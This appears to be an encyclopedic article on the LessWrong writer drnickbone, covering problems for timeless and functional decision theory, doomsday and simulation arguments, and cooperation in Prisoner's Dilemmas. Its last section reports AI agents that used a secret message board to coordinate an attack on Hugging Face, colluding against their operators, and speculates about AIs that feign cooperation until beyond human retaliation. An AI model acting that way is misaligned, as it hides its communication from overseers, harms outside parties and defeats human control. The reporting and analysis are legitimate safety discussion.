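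Arif Ahmed and Huw Price, whom the draft also quotes, reply to CDT's defenders that if everyone knows the supposedly irrational strategy does better on average, it is rational to follow it. In Newcomb's problem, one-boxers of every kind can expect more than two-boxers of every kind, so a CDT agent would gain by becoming a one-boxer. In Problem 1, two-boxers do better only if they aren't running TDT, so the same argument doesn't show that TDT agents should two-box. If they did, they would get $1,000.

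One commenter on *Problematic Problems for TDT* argued that TDT does as well as it could have in drnickbone's problems, whereas CDT could have done better in Newcomb's problem. The commenter acknowledged that a CDT agent that finds box B empty will also say it did its best, because one-boxing would have given it nothing. The two theories disagree about what an agent "could have done."

Another commenter distinguished winning as much as possible from winning more than any other agent. Suppose Omega ran Newcomb's problem as usual but gave every CDT agent $1 billion for showing up. A TDT agent could not win more than a CDT agent, but it should still leave with $1,000,000 rather than $1,000. On this account, a problem is unfair when the most an agent can win is less than the most some other agent can win. This describes Problem 1 well, but it defines fairness by results rather than by how Omega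 sets the payoffs.

### A bad problem for every theory

Problem 2 doesn't depend on anything specific to TDT. A commenter replaced TDT with an arbitrary theory, XDT. An XDT agent then wins the prize at most 10% of the time, while an agent using some other theory, YDT, can win it by repeating Omega's simulation, given enough computing power. The commenter suggested that there might therefore be no best decision theory.

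Problem 1 generalises less well. If Omega simulates a CDT agent, that agent two-boxes, so box B is empty and nobody gets more than $1,000. It is also unclear what a CDT agent would do in its own version of Problem 2. Drnickbone thought the agent might try to simulate itself and never finish. Omega could then treat all ten boxes as tied at zero and fill box 1, but if the agent could work that out, it would take box 1 and undo the tie.

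The commenter compared the result to Gödel's incompleteness theorem. Any consistent, sufficiently strong set of axioms for arithmetic that a computer can list leaves some true sentence unproved. Adding that sentence as an axiom produces a new system with its own unprovable true sentence. Similarly, adding a rule to TDT for handling its bad problem produces a new theory with a different bad problem. No computable theory can include the right answer to every such problem.

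The comparison has limits. An agent with a halting oracle could escape if Omega had none, because Omega couldn't simulate it. Self-reference alone doesn't make a problem equivalent to a Gödel sentence. And even if no theory is best because each has a bad problem of its own, one theory may still do better than another on the rest. A commenter who liked the comparison doubted that it could help repair the definition of fairness, saying that excluding these problems would be like proving arithmetic complete "except for things that are like Godel sentences".

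Vladimir Nesov's simpler problem shows what Problem 2 adds. One of two boxes contains $100. Omega has simulated the agent in its present situation and put the money in the box that the simulated agent didn't choose. This is a diagonal problem because any definite answer the agent's procedure gives is wrong. But an agent that chooses at random wins half the time, for an average of $50. People face milder versions when they choose a safe combination or an escape route that somebody else is trying to guess.

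Nesov's Omega simulates whoever is playing, so no other kind of agent has an advantage. If random choice is impossible, everyone gets nothing. Problem 2 differs because Omega simulates a TDT agent even when someone else is playing, and because its tie-breaking rule guarantees that player a win when the TDT agent randomises.

### Which problems agents will meet

One commenter thought drnickbone's last question, about which problems agents are likely to meet, mattered more than whether the problems are fair. People don't yet know what their AI systems will face, so the commenter advised keeping the ability to reason about decision theory as people do now, rather than fixing a formal decision theory in advance.

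Others doubted that agents would face even Newcomb's problem. Defenders offered examples such as negotiating with someone who can read an AI's source code, or trading in a market where hundreds of near-identical programs are running. The market example also makes drnickbone's problems more plausible, because a competitor has good reason to simulate a program with many copies. The competitor can profit from knowing what the program will do, even without caring about decision theory.

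### What later proofs established

In late 2014, drnickbone's argument became a theorem in provability logic, which is ordinary logic plus a symbol for "Peano arithmetic proves that". Peano arithmetic is a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. In this setting, a decision problem is a list of formulas, one for each outcome, with a gap for the agent's action. A decision theory is a list of formulas, one for each action, with a gap for the problem. The theory can refer to the problem only inside statements about what is provable, so an agent using it can reason about the problem but cannot simply run it. A fixed-point theorem guarantees that every such theory gives a definite answer to every such problem.

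A problem P is fair, or "extensional", if for any two agents with actions a and b,

(a ↔ b) → (P(a) ↔ P(b)).

That is, agents that act alike get the same outcome. The proof system must be able to prove this about P.

An "evil" problem for a theory T is defined in terms of b, the action T takes when it faces that problem. An agent gets the second-best outcome if its action matches b, and the best outcome if it doesn't. The fixed-point theorem supplies b, even though the definition looks circular. The problem is extensional because b is fixed in advance and the outcome depends only on the agent's action, not its code. T always gets the second-best outcome, while a trivial program that always takes some other action gets the best. So every decision theory of this kind does worse than a simple rival on some fair problem.

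The companion theorem, from November 2014, is more encouraging. For every provably extensional problem, there is a true statement φ that, when added to UDT's axioms, lets it get the best available outcome. This version of UDT goes through the outcomes from best to worst until it finds a proof that some action leads to one. Since the problem is extensional, each action has one fixed outcome, and φ can list these outcomes. UDT then finds a proof that the best action leads to the best available outcome, and it can't find a proof of anything better because its axioms are true.

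One theorem shows that every theory does badly on some problem, and the other shows that for every problem, some version of UDT does well. They are compatible because the version can change with the problem. Suppose UDT with the ordinary axioms takes action 1 in its evil problem, where action 2 leads to the best outcome. Adding φ to the axioms gives a version that can prove action 2 is best and takes it. But that version is a different theory, with an evil problem of its own. The theorem about UDT also gives no method for finding φ, and in this proof, supplying φ amounts to giving the agent the payoff table.

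*Improving the modal UDT optimality result* gives a stronger theorem. On any provably extensional problem, UDT does at least as well as a given rival if UDT's proof system can prove what the rival does and what outcome the rival gets. This suggests that the rival wins in an evil problem by having information that UDT lacks, rather than by reasoning better about what to do with it.

The formal definition of fairness is also narrow. Suppose Omega fills box B only if it can prove that the agent will one-box. Two agents might both one-box but get different amounts because Omega can prove it of only one of them. Such a problem isn't extensional, although its payoffs depend only on what the agent does and what Omega predicts. There are two problems of this general kind on which no single theory in the logic can do as well as possible.

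By September 2018, the difficulty had also been found in asymptotic decision theory, which is for an agent that faces a problem repeatedly and learns how its choices affect the results. The agent keeps a list of models of its situation, discards those that don't match what happens, and acts on the remaining model that predicts the best result. *Asymptotic Decision Theory (Improved Writeup)* uses a version of drnickbone's argument to explain why an earlier proof about the theory fails.

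In this version, Omega predicts which of two boxes a chosen theory would take and puts $1,000 in the other. One box is also shiny, which the agent values at $10. An agent with the chosen theory expects to miss the $1,000 whichever box it takes, so it takes the shiny one. Every other agent takes the plain box and gets $1,000. Agents that take the same box get the same payoff, so the problem is fair by the usual definition.

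The post considers a replacement, "regret-free" problems, in which an agent never expects that it would have done better by optimising for a false picture of the world. The shiny-box problem is not regret-free, but it becomes so if Omega predicts whoever is actually choosing, as in Nesov's problem. Every theory then gets $0 or $10. The post rejects the definition for general use because some regret-free problems still disadvantage other theories. Defining regret separately for each theory would let simple agents dismiss reasonable problems as unfair.

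### Functional decision theory and Schwarz's objection

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares later proposed functional decision theory (FDT) as a successor to TDT. An FDT agent considers what would happen if the function that determines its decision gave one output or another. In his critique *On Functional Decision Theory*, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz quotes their paper's claim that FDT does at least as well as CDT and EDT in all fair dilemmas. Yudkowsky and Soares count a dilemma as fair if the agent is not mistaken about its situation and if what it gets depends only on how it behaves, or would behave, in that dilemma.

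Drnickbone's Problem 1 directly challenges this claim if Omega simulates an FDT agent, because the FDT agent one-boxes and a CDT agent gets $1,000 more. FDT's defenders could answer that the dilemma isn't fair, because the CDT agent's payoff depends partly on what the FDT function outputs, which isn't the CDT agent's own behaviour. But the same dilemma would be fair for the FDT agent, and a definition that makes a dilemma fair for one agent and unfair for another is a poor basis for comparing them.

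Schwarz objects that "depends" can be read in different ways. If it means that the agent's behaviour is evidence about the outcome, EDT will often do better than FDT. If it means that the outcome would change with the behaviour, defenders of CDT will say that Newcomb's problem is unfair, because the payoff also depends on what is already in the opaque box. He accepts that there is a reading on which FDT agents do better in many fair problems, but he thinks that reading is tailored to FDT.

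Schwarz also questions how to count winnings. Suppose both of Newcomb's boxes are transparent. Whatever the agent sees in them, it gets $1,000 more by taking both. FDT agents do better only if the comparison counts their greater chance of finding the million there. Schwarz accepts that this matters to an engineer deciding what sort of agent to build. But an engineer would also avoid FDT in a world that punished FDT agents, and that would not make FDT wrong.

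In Schwarz's own example of FDT losing, a man is deciding whether to have children. He is sure that they would make him miserable, but he would still value existing, and he has reason to think his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If following FDT meant not having children, he would probably not exist, so under FDT he should have them. A CDT agent with the same father stays childless and is happier. The example has the same structure as Problem 1, with the father in place of the simulated agent.

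The replies to Schwarz also resemble those to drnickbone. In January 2019 the commenter artifax argued that the cases where CDT does better are impossible if predictions are perfect, and that no theory can protect an agent from an environment that punishes it for its theory. Schwarz answered that the cases were possible because his predictors were only highly reliable. In 2022 another commenter objected that the example about children gives the two agents different problems, since the FDT agent's alternative to a miserable life is not existing. TDT's defenders had made the same objection to Problem 1 ten years earlier.

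Later in 2022 a commenter called James compared decision problems to software tests. On this view, each problem is a program that takes a strategy and returns a score, and a theory passes if it picks the strategy with the highest score. James claimed that FDT passes every such test. Schwarz replied that FDT is still only a sketch, and that somebody has to decide what counts as passing. Drnickbone's argument raises a further difficulty, because a test can contain a copy of the theory it is testing. In Problem 1 with a simulated FDT agent, for example, FDT one-boxes although two-boxing has the highest score.

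## Drnickbone on the doomsday argument, simulation and cooperation with AI

Drnickbone joined LessWrong in January 2012, four months before publishing the problems for TDT. Drnickbone's first two posts were about whether people can estimate how long humanity will last from their own place in its history. Later posts were about why people cooperate when they could safely cheat, and whether AI systems might cooperate with people.

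### The doomsday argument

The doomsday argument, which Brandon Carter and John Leslie developed, holds that humanity will probably end sooner than other evidence suggests. In *Reasoning about doom*, Schwarz sets out a version by the philosopher Nick Bostrom with two hypotheses. The total number of humans who ever live is 100 billion under Early Doom and 100 trillion under Late Doom.

Suppose the two hypotheses seem equally likely at first, and you then learn that you are about the 60 billionth human. If you were equally likely to have been any human who ever lives, the chance of having your birth rank is 1 in 100 billion under Early Doom and 1 in 100 trillion under Late Doom. Your rank is 1,000 times as likely under Early Doom, so the probability of Early Doom rises from 50% to 1,000/1,001, or about 99.9%. A starting probability of only 1% would rise to about 91%.

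The premise that you could have been any human comes from the self-sampling assumption (SSA), under which you reason as if you were a random member of a group of observers called your reference class. The strong self-sampling assumption (SSSA) applies the same idea to moments, so you reason as if your present observation were a random draw from all the observations in the class. Many people resist the doomsday argument by using a separate principle, the self-indication assumption (SIA), under which your existence is evidence for hypotheses with more observers.

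### Counting observations instead of people

Drnickbone's first post, *Doomsday Argument with Strong Self-Sampling Assumption* (2012), compares the self-sampling assumption (SSA) with the strong self-sampling assumption (SSSA), using the widest possible reference class for both. Under SSA, you are a random observer and should expect roughly as many people to come after you as came before. Under SSSA, you are a random observation and should expect roughly as much observing time to come as has already passed. The two assumptions give different dates for doomsday because life expectancy at birth was little more than ten years for most of history, so a large share of the people ever born made few observations.

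| | Counting births | Counting person-years |
|---|---|---|
| Total so far | about 100 billion | 1–2 trillion |
| Added each year in 2012 | about 150 million | about 7 billion |
| Time until the total doubles | about 700 years | about 200 years |

If the population grew to 10 or 14 billion, the second estimate would be shorter still. Drnickbone also found it striking that over 20% of all observations so far had happened since 1900. If the population grows exponentially, peaks briefly and then collapses, most observations happen near the peak, so an observation in 2012 is typical.

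The 200 years is only a central estimate. There is a 90% chance that a random observation falls outside the first and last 5% of the total, so the future should contain between one nineteenth and nineteen times as much observing time as the past. Drnickbone gave this range as 100 billion to 40 trillion person-years, which is 14 to about 5,700 years at 7 billion people. A commenter correctly suspected that the average of the possible futures lay much further off than the halfway point suggests. With no other information, the chance that the final total exceeds k times the present one is 1/k, so the median total is twice the present one but the average is infinite.

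Another commenter asked why the argument should take account of lifespans but not wars, murder rates or research on bioweapons. Drnickbone replied that counting person-years requires only the size of the population at each date, whereas counting births also requires a guess at the birth rate. This is a good reason to count person-years rather than births, but it doesn't answer the commenter's wider point that much better evidence about human survival is available.

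A third commenter doubted the population model, since many models would predict the present equally well. Drnickbone answered that a population grows and then collapses when it lives on something it cannot replace, like yeast in a vat of sugar. Drnickbone added that our observations would be unusually early if humanity spread into space or stayed at 10 billion for more than a thousand years. But a thousand years at 10 billion adds 10 trillion person-years, which would put us around 13% of the way through, and that is hardly surprising. Our position would be very surprising only if humanity spread into space and had trillions of times as many people.

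### What counts as a random observation

The choice of reference class matters more than any of these numbers. One commenter proposed counting only people who understand the doomsday argument, perhaps 10,000 since 1983, which would leave about ten years. Drnickbone replied that this would predict an end to discussion of the argument, which needn't mean an end to humanity. If humanity survived for long, people would return to the subject, so today's readers would be unusually early members of the class. Drnickbone preferred to give each possible class a prior probability, higher for simpler classes, and to test classes and population models together against what we observe.

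The longest exchange was with a commenter who denied that our experience is a random sample. The commenter argued that it is a convenience sample, which we use because it is the only one we have. Drnickbone answered with an example of Bostrom's. Suppose the universe's background radiation has a temperature of 1 kelvin according to one theory and 3 kelvin according to another. If the universe is infinite, both theories predict that somebody will measure 3 kelvin, because a few observers in the 1-kelvin universe will get misleading results. Our measurement of 3 kelvin supports the second theory only if we assume that our observations are typical. Drnickbone saw no formal difference between this and the doomsday argument. The commenter still saw one, because the physicists sample at random and nobody sampled us.

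The example shows that science in a very large universe needs some assumption about typicality, but not that the assumption must cover every observation by anyone. A reference class of scientists measuring background radiation at our stage of history would support the 3-kelvin theory just as strongly, and it would exclude people in the distant future. Drnickbone acknowledges in the post that Bostrom thought SSSA offered a way out of the doomsday argument for this kind of reason.

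Another objection relied on the widest reference class. If most observers in it are not human, extending humanity's future hardly changes the total number of observers, so your birth rank is almost no evidence of how long humanity will last. This holds if humanity's fate is independent of other civilisations' fates. But if all civilisations tend to last about equally long, being early in yours is again evidence that the typical civilisation is short-lived, which is the conclusion as drnickbone had stated it.

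### Why self-indication may not help

In a sequel, also from early 2012, Drnickbone asks whether SIA cancels the doomsday argument. At first it seems to. Suppose there is only one civilisation, with either 200 billion observers in total (H1) or a trillion times as many (H2). SIA makes H2 a trillion times more likely relative to H1. Learning that you are about the 100 billionth human makes H1 a trillion times more likely relative to H2, which cancels the first shift.

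But SIA favours a third hypothesis over both, that there are infinitely many civilisations and observers. Drnickbone splits this into H3.1, in which the average civilisation has 200 billion observers, and H3.2, in which it has a trillion times as many. Both contain infinitely many observers, so SIA doesn't favour either, and it no longer cancels the doomsday argument, which favours H3.1 by a factor of a trillion.

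The conclusion is also bleaker than before. If a civilisation that spreads into space has R times as many observers as one that stays at home, and each civilisation spreads with probability p, the average number of observers is about 200 billion × (1 + pR). This stays near 200 billion only if p is below 1/R. Drnickbone thought R was at least a trillion and perhaps 10²⁴, so almost every civilisation must fail to spread. There is more hope if the universe is finite. For example, if there are 1,000 civilisations and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of spreading, there is a 90% chance that none does, in which case everyone lives on their home planet, as we do.

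Simpson (2016), in *Apocalypse Now?*, reached a similar result by averaging over the ways observers might be distributed in space. Preferring more observers in total then doesn't change the number to expect locally, so the doomsday argument survives under both SSA and SIA. By contrast, *Alternatives to the self-indication assumption are doomed* (2024) defends SIA partly because it avoids the doomsday argument, and argues that every other view must accept that argument.

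The weak step in drnickbone's version is the comparison of two infinities. If SIA compares the average number of observers per civilisation instead of the infinite totals, H3.2 regains its trillionfold advantage and the shifts cancel again. Drnickbone's replies to commenters suggest a different difficulty for such repairs. One commenter had proposed full non-indexical conditioning, which counts as evidence only the fact that somebody exists with exactly your memories. In an infinite universe such a person is certain to exist, so the rule gives no evidence about whether the universe is at 1 kelvin or 3 kelvin. If the universe is finite, the rule favours crowded universes, where such a person is more likely to exist. But if civilisations are common and none has reached us, each must have a very small chance of spreading, which drnickbone estimates at below one in a trillion.

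The commenter pointed out that this is a version of the Great Filter, the idea that some step between lifeless matter and a spacefaring civilisation is extremely improbable. A civilisation could stay on its home planet for a very long time, so drnickbone's crowded universe may rule out a future in space without implying that extinction is near.

### Simulation

Bostrom's simulation argument starts from the idea that advanced civilisations could simulate huge numbers of people. He concludes that at least one of three things is true: civilisations nearly always die out before reaching that stage, those that reach it hardly ever run such simulations, or we are almost certainly in one. *Why Doomsday arguments are better than simulation arguments* argues that anyone sympathetic to doomsday reasoning should resist the idea that we are simulated.

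In the comments on the sequel, drnickbone used simulation to object to full non-indexical conditioning. A universe that expanding civilisations have filled with observers is even more likely to contain somebody with your memories than one full of short-lived civilisations. The rule therefore favours the hypothesis that such a civilisation has put us in a simulation or experiment and made the universe look empty. Drnickbone considered this "pretty devastating" to the rule, because it leads people to distrust the observations they started from. It is unclear from the comments whether drnickbone accepted Bostrom's own argument.

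In *The Simulation Hypothesis Undercuts the SIA/Great Filter Doomsday Argument*, Xu draws on interviews with Carl Shulman and uses the possibility of simulation to argue against the doomsday conclusion. If expanding civilisations simulate many people in our position, SIA no longer clearly favours a universe in which civilisations die out early.

### Cooperation when the end is in sight

Later in 2012, drnickbone returned to the Prisoner's Dilemma in *How do we really escape Prisoners’ Dilemmas?* If the same two players meet repeatedly, each can do well with tit for tat, which means cooperating at first and then copying the other player's last move. But drnickbone points out that every real series has a maximum length, and a player who defects only in the last possible round does slightly better against tit for tat. Once everybody does that, players gain by defecting in the last two rounds,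 then the last three, until nobody cooperates. Yet people tip in foreign restaurants they will never visit again, and cooperate about half the time in games they know they will play only once.

Drnickbone considered several explanations, including the effort of working out when defection is safe, competition between groups, emotional commitments such as loyalty and vengefulness, and reputation. None seemed enough on its own. For example, if a vengeful nature deters cheats, somebody who only pretends to be vengeful gets the same protection without having to take revenge.

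Drnickbone's most original suggestion was that commitment and reputation together reward people who can predict one another. In such a society, people benefit when others correctly expect them to cooperate, much as one-boxers benefit from being predicted correctly in Newcomb's problem. Reasoning like TDT might therefore have evolved from tit for tat. Drnickbone had written the post largely to raise this idea, but later noted that nobody had responded to it.

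Commenters focused on the unravelling. One imagined a game with a 90% chance of continuing after each round and a limit of 10,000 rounds. The chance of reaching the limit is less than 10⁻⁴⁰⁰, so evolution could never favour a player who defects only then. Drnickbone accepted this but proposed "Grumpy-Old-Man", a player who stops cooperating after 150 rounds. This lowers fitness so little that the trait could spread by chance, after which selection might favour stopping earlier and earlier. The best explanation drnickbone heard for cooperation near the end of life was that victims could take revenge on a dead person's family.

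### From simulated brains to cooperative AI

In November 2012, drnickbone posted a short note about an IBM brain-simulation project. Modha (2012), who led the project, had just announced a new milestone in *1014*. Drnickbone said the work was nothing like a real brain simulation but showed that the necessary hardware was close, and expected "quite a long overhang" before the software caught up. Someone replying in the thread calculated that IBM had simulated about eight times as many neurons as in its previous report, but that the simulation now ran about 1,500 times slower than real time, compared with about 400 times slower before. That implies the hardware had become roughly twice as powerful within months. But IBM's simulated neurons were much simpler than real ones, and nobody knew how to make them do anything useful.

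Drnickbone returned to LessWrong in 2026 because of an attack by AI agents. According to Platformer and Ingram, up to several thousand agents used a secret message board during internal cybersecurity tests at OpenAI to coordinate a successful attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Researchers from METR and Redwood Research published a 91-page investigation on 26 August, and drnickbone's post appeared within about a week.

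In *AI Co-operation and AI Alignment*, drnickbone asks whether people could build a cooperative relationship with AIs more easily than they could give AIs human values. People disagree about values, nobody knows how to write them into a program, and an AI's values might not stay fixed. Even if people succeeded, the result would look like slavery, and the AIs might end up obeying a few powerful people. Cooperation requires only that each side has reason to respect the other's goals, even if it doesn't share them. The agents in the attack had been rewarded for solving different problems, yet they worked together without anyone telling them to.

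Clark (2026), in *Import AI 471*, quotes a similar observation from the researcher Ajeya Cotra, who found that agents often helped their "peers" when this did nothing for their own task. But she also thought the incident was "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". The agents were cooperating with one another against the interests of the people running them. One explanation that circulated on LessWrong was that the agents were copies of the same models, so cooperation was rational for them. If so, they were more like TDT agents with linked decisions, or CliqueBots, than partners in reciprocal altruism, and their behaviour is weak evidence of how AIs would treat people.

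Drnickbone recognised that AIs might stop cooperating once they no longer needed or feared people, and therefore proposed instilling cooperative "instincts" or "habits" while people could still threaten them. The hope was that AIs would later see at least some value in keeping people around. Liechtenstein, Vatican City and Nauru similarly survive among nuclear powers that could destroy them. Drnickbone admitted that this might be naive. In the only reply in the stored thread, a commenter predicted that the boundaries would soon blur.

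The 2012 post suggests why the plan is difficult. An AI that expects to become too powerful for humans to retaliate against can foresee the last round in which cooperation benefits it, and an AI that only pretends to have cooperative habits would get the same benefits until then. Genuine habits would solve this, but the AI would have to keep them as it became more powerful. Instilling these habits would require less of its designers than giving it the whole of human values, but they would still have to keep its values stable, which is one of the problems that led drnickbone to look for an alternative to alignment.
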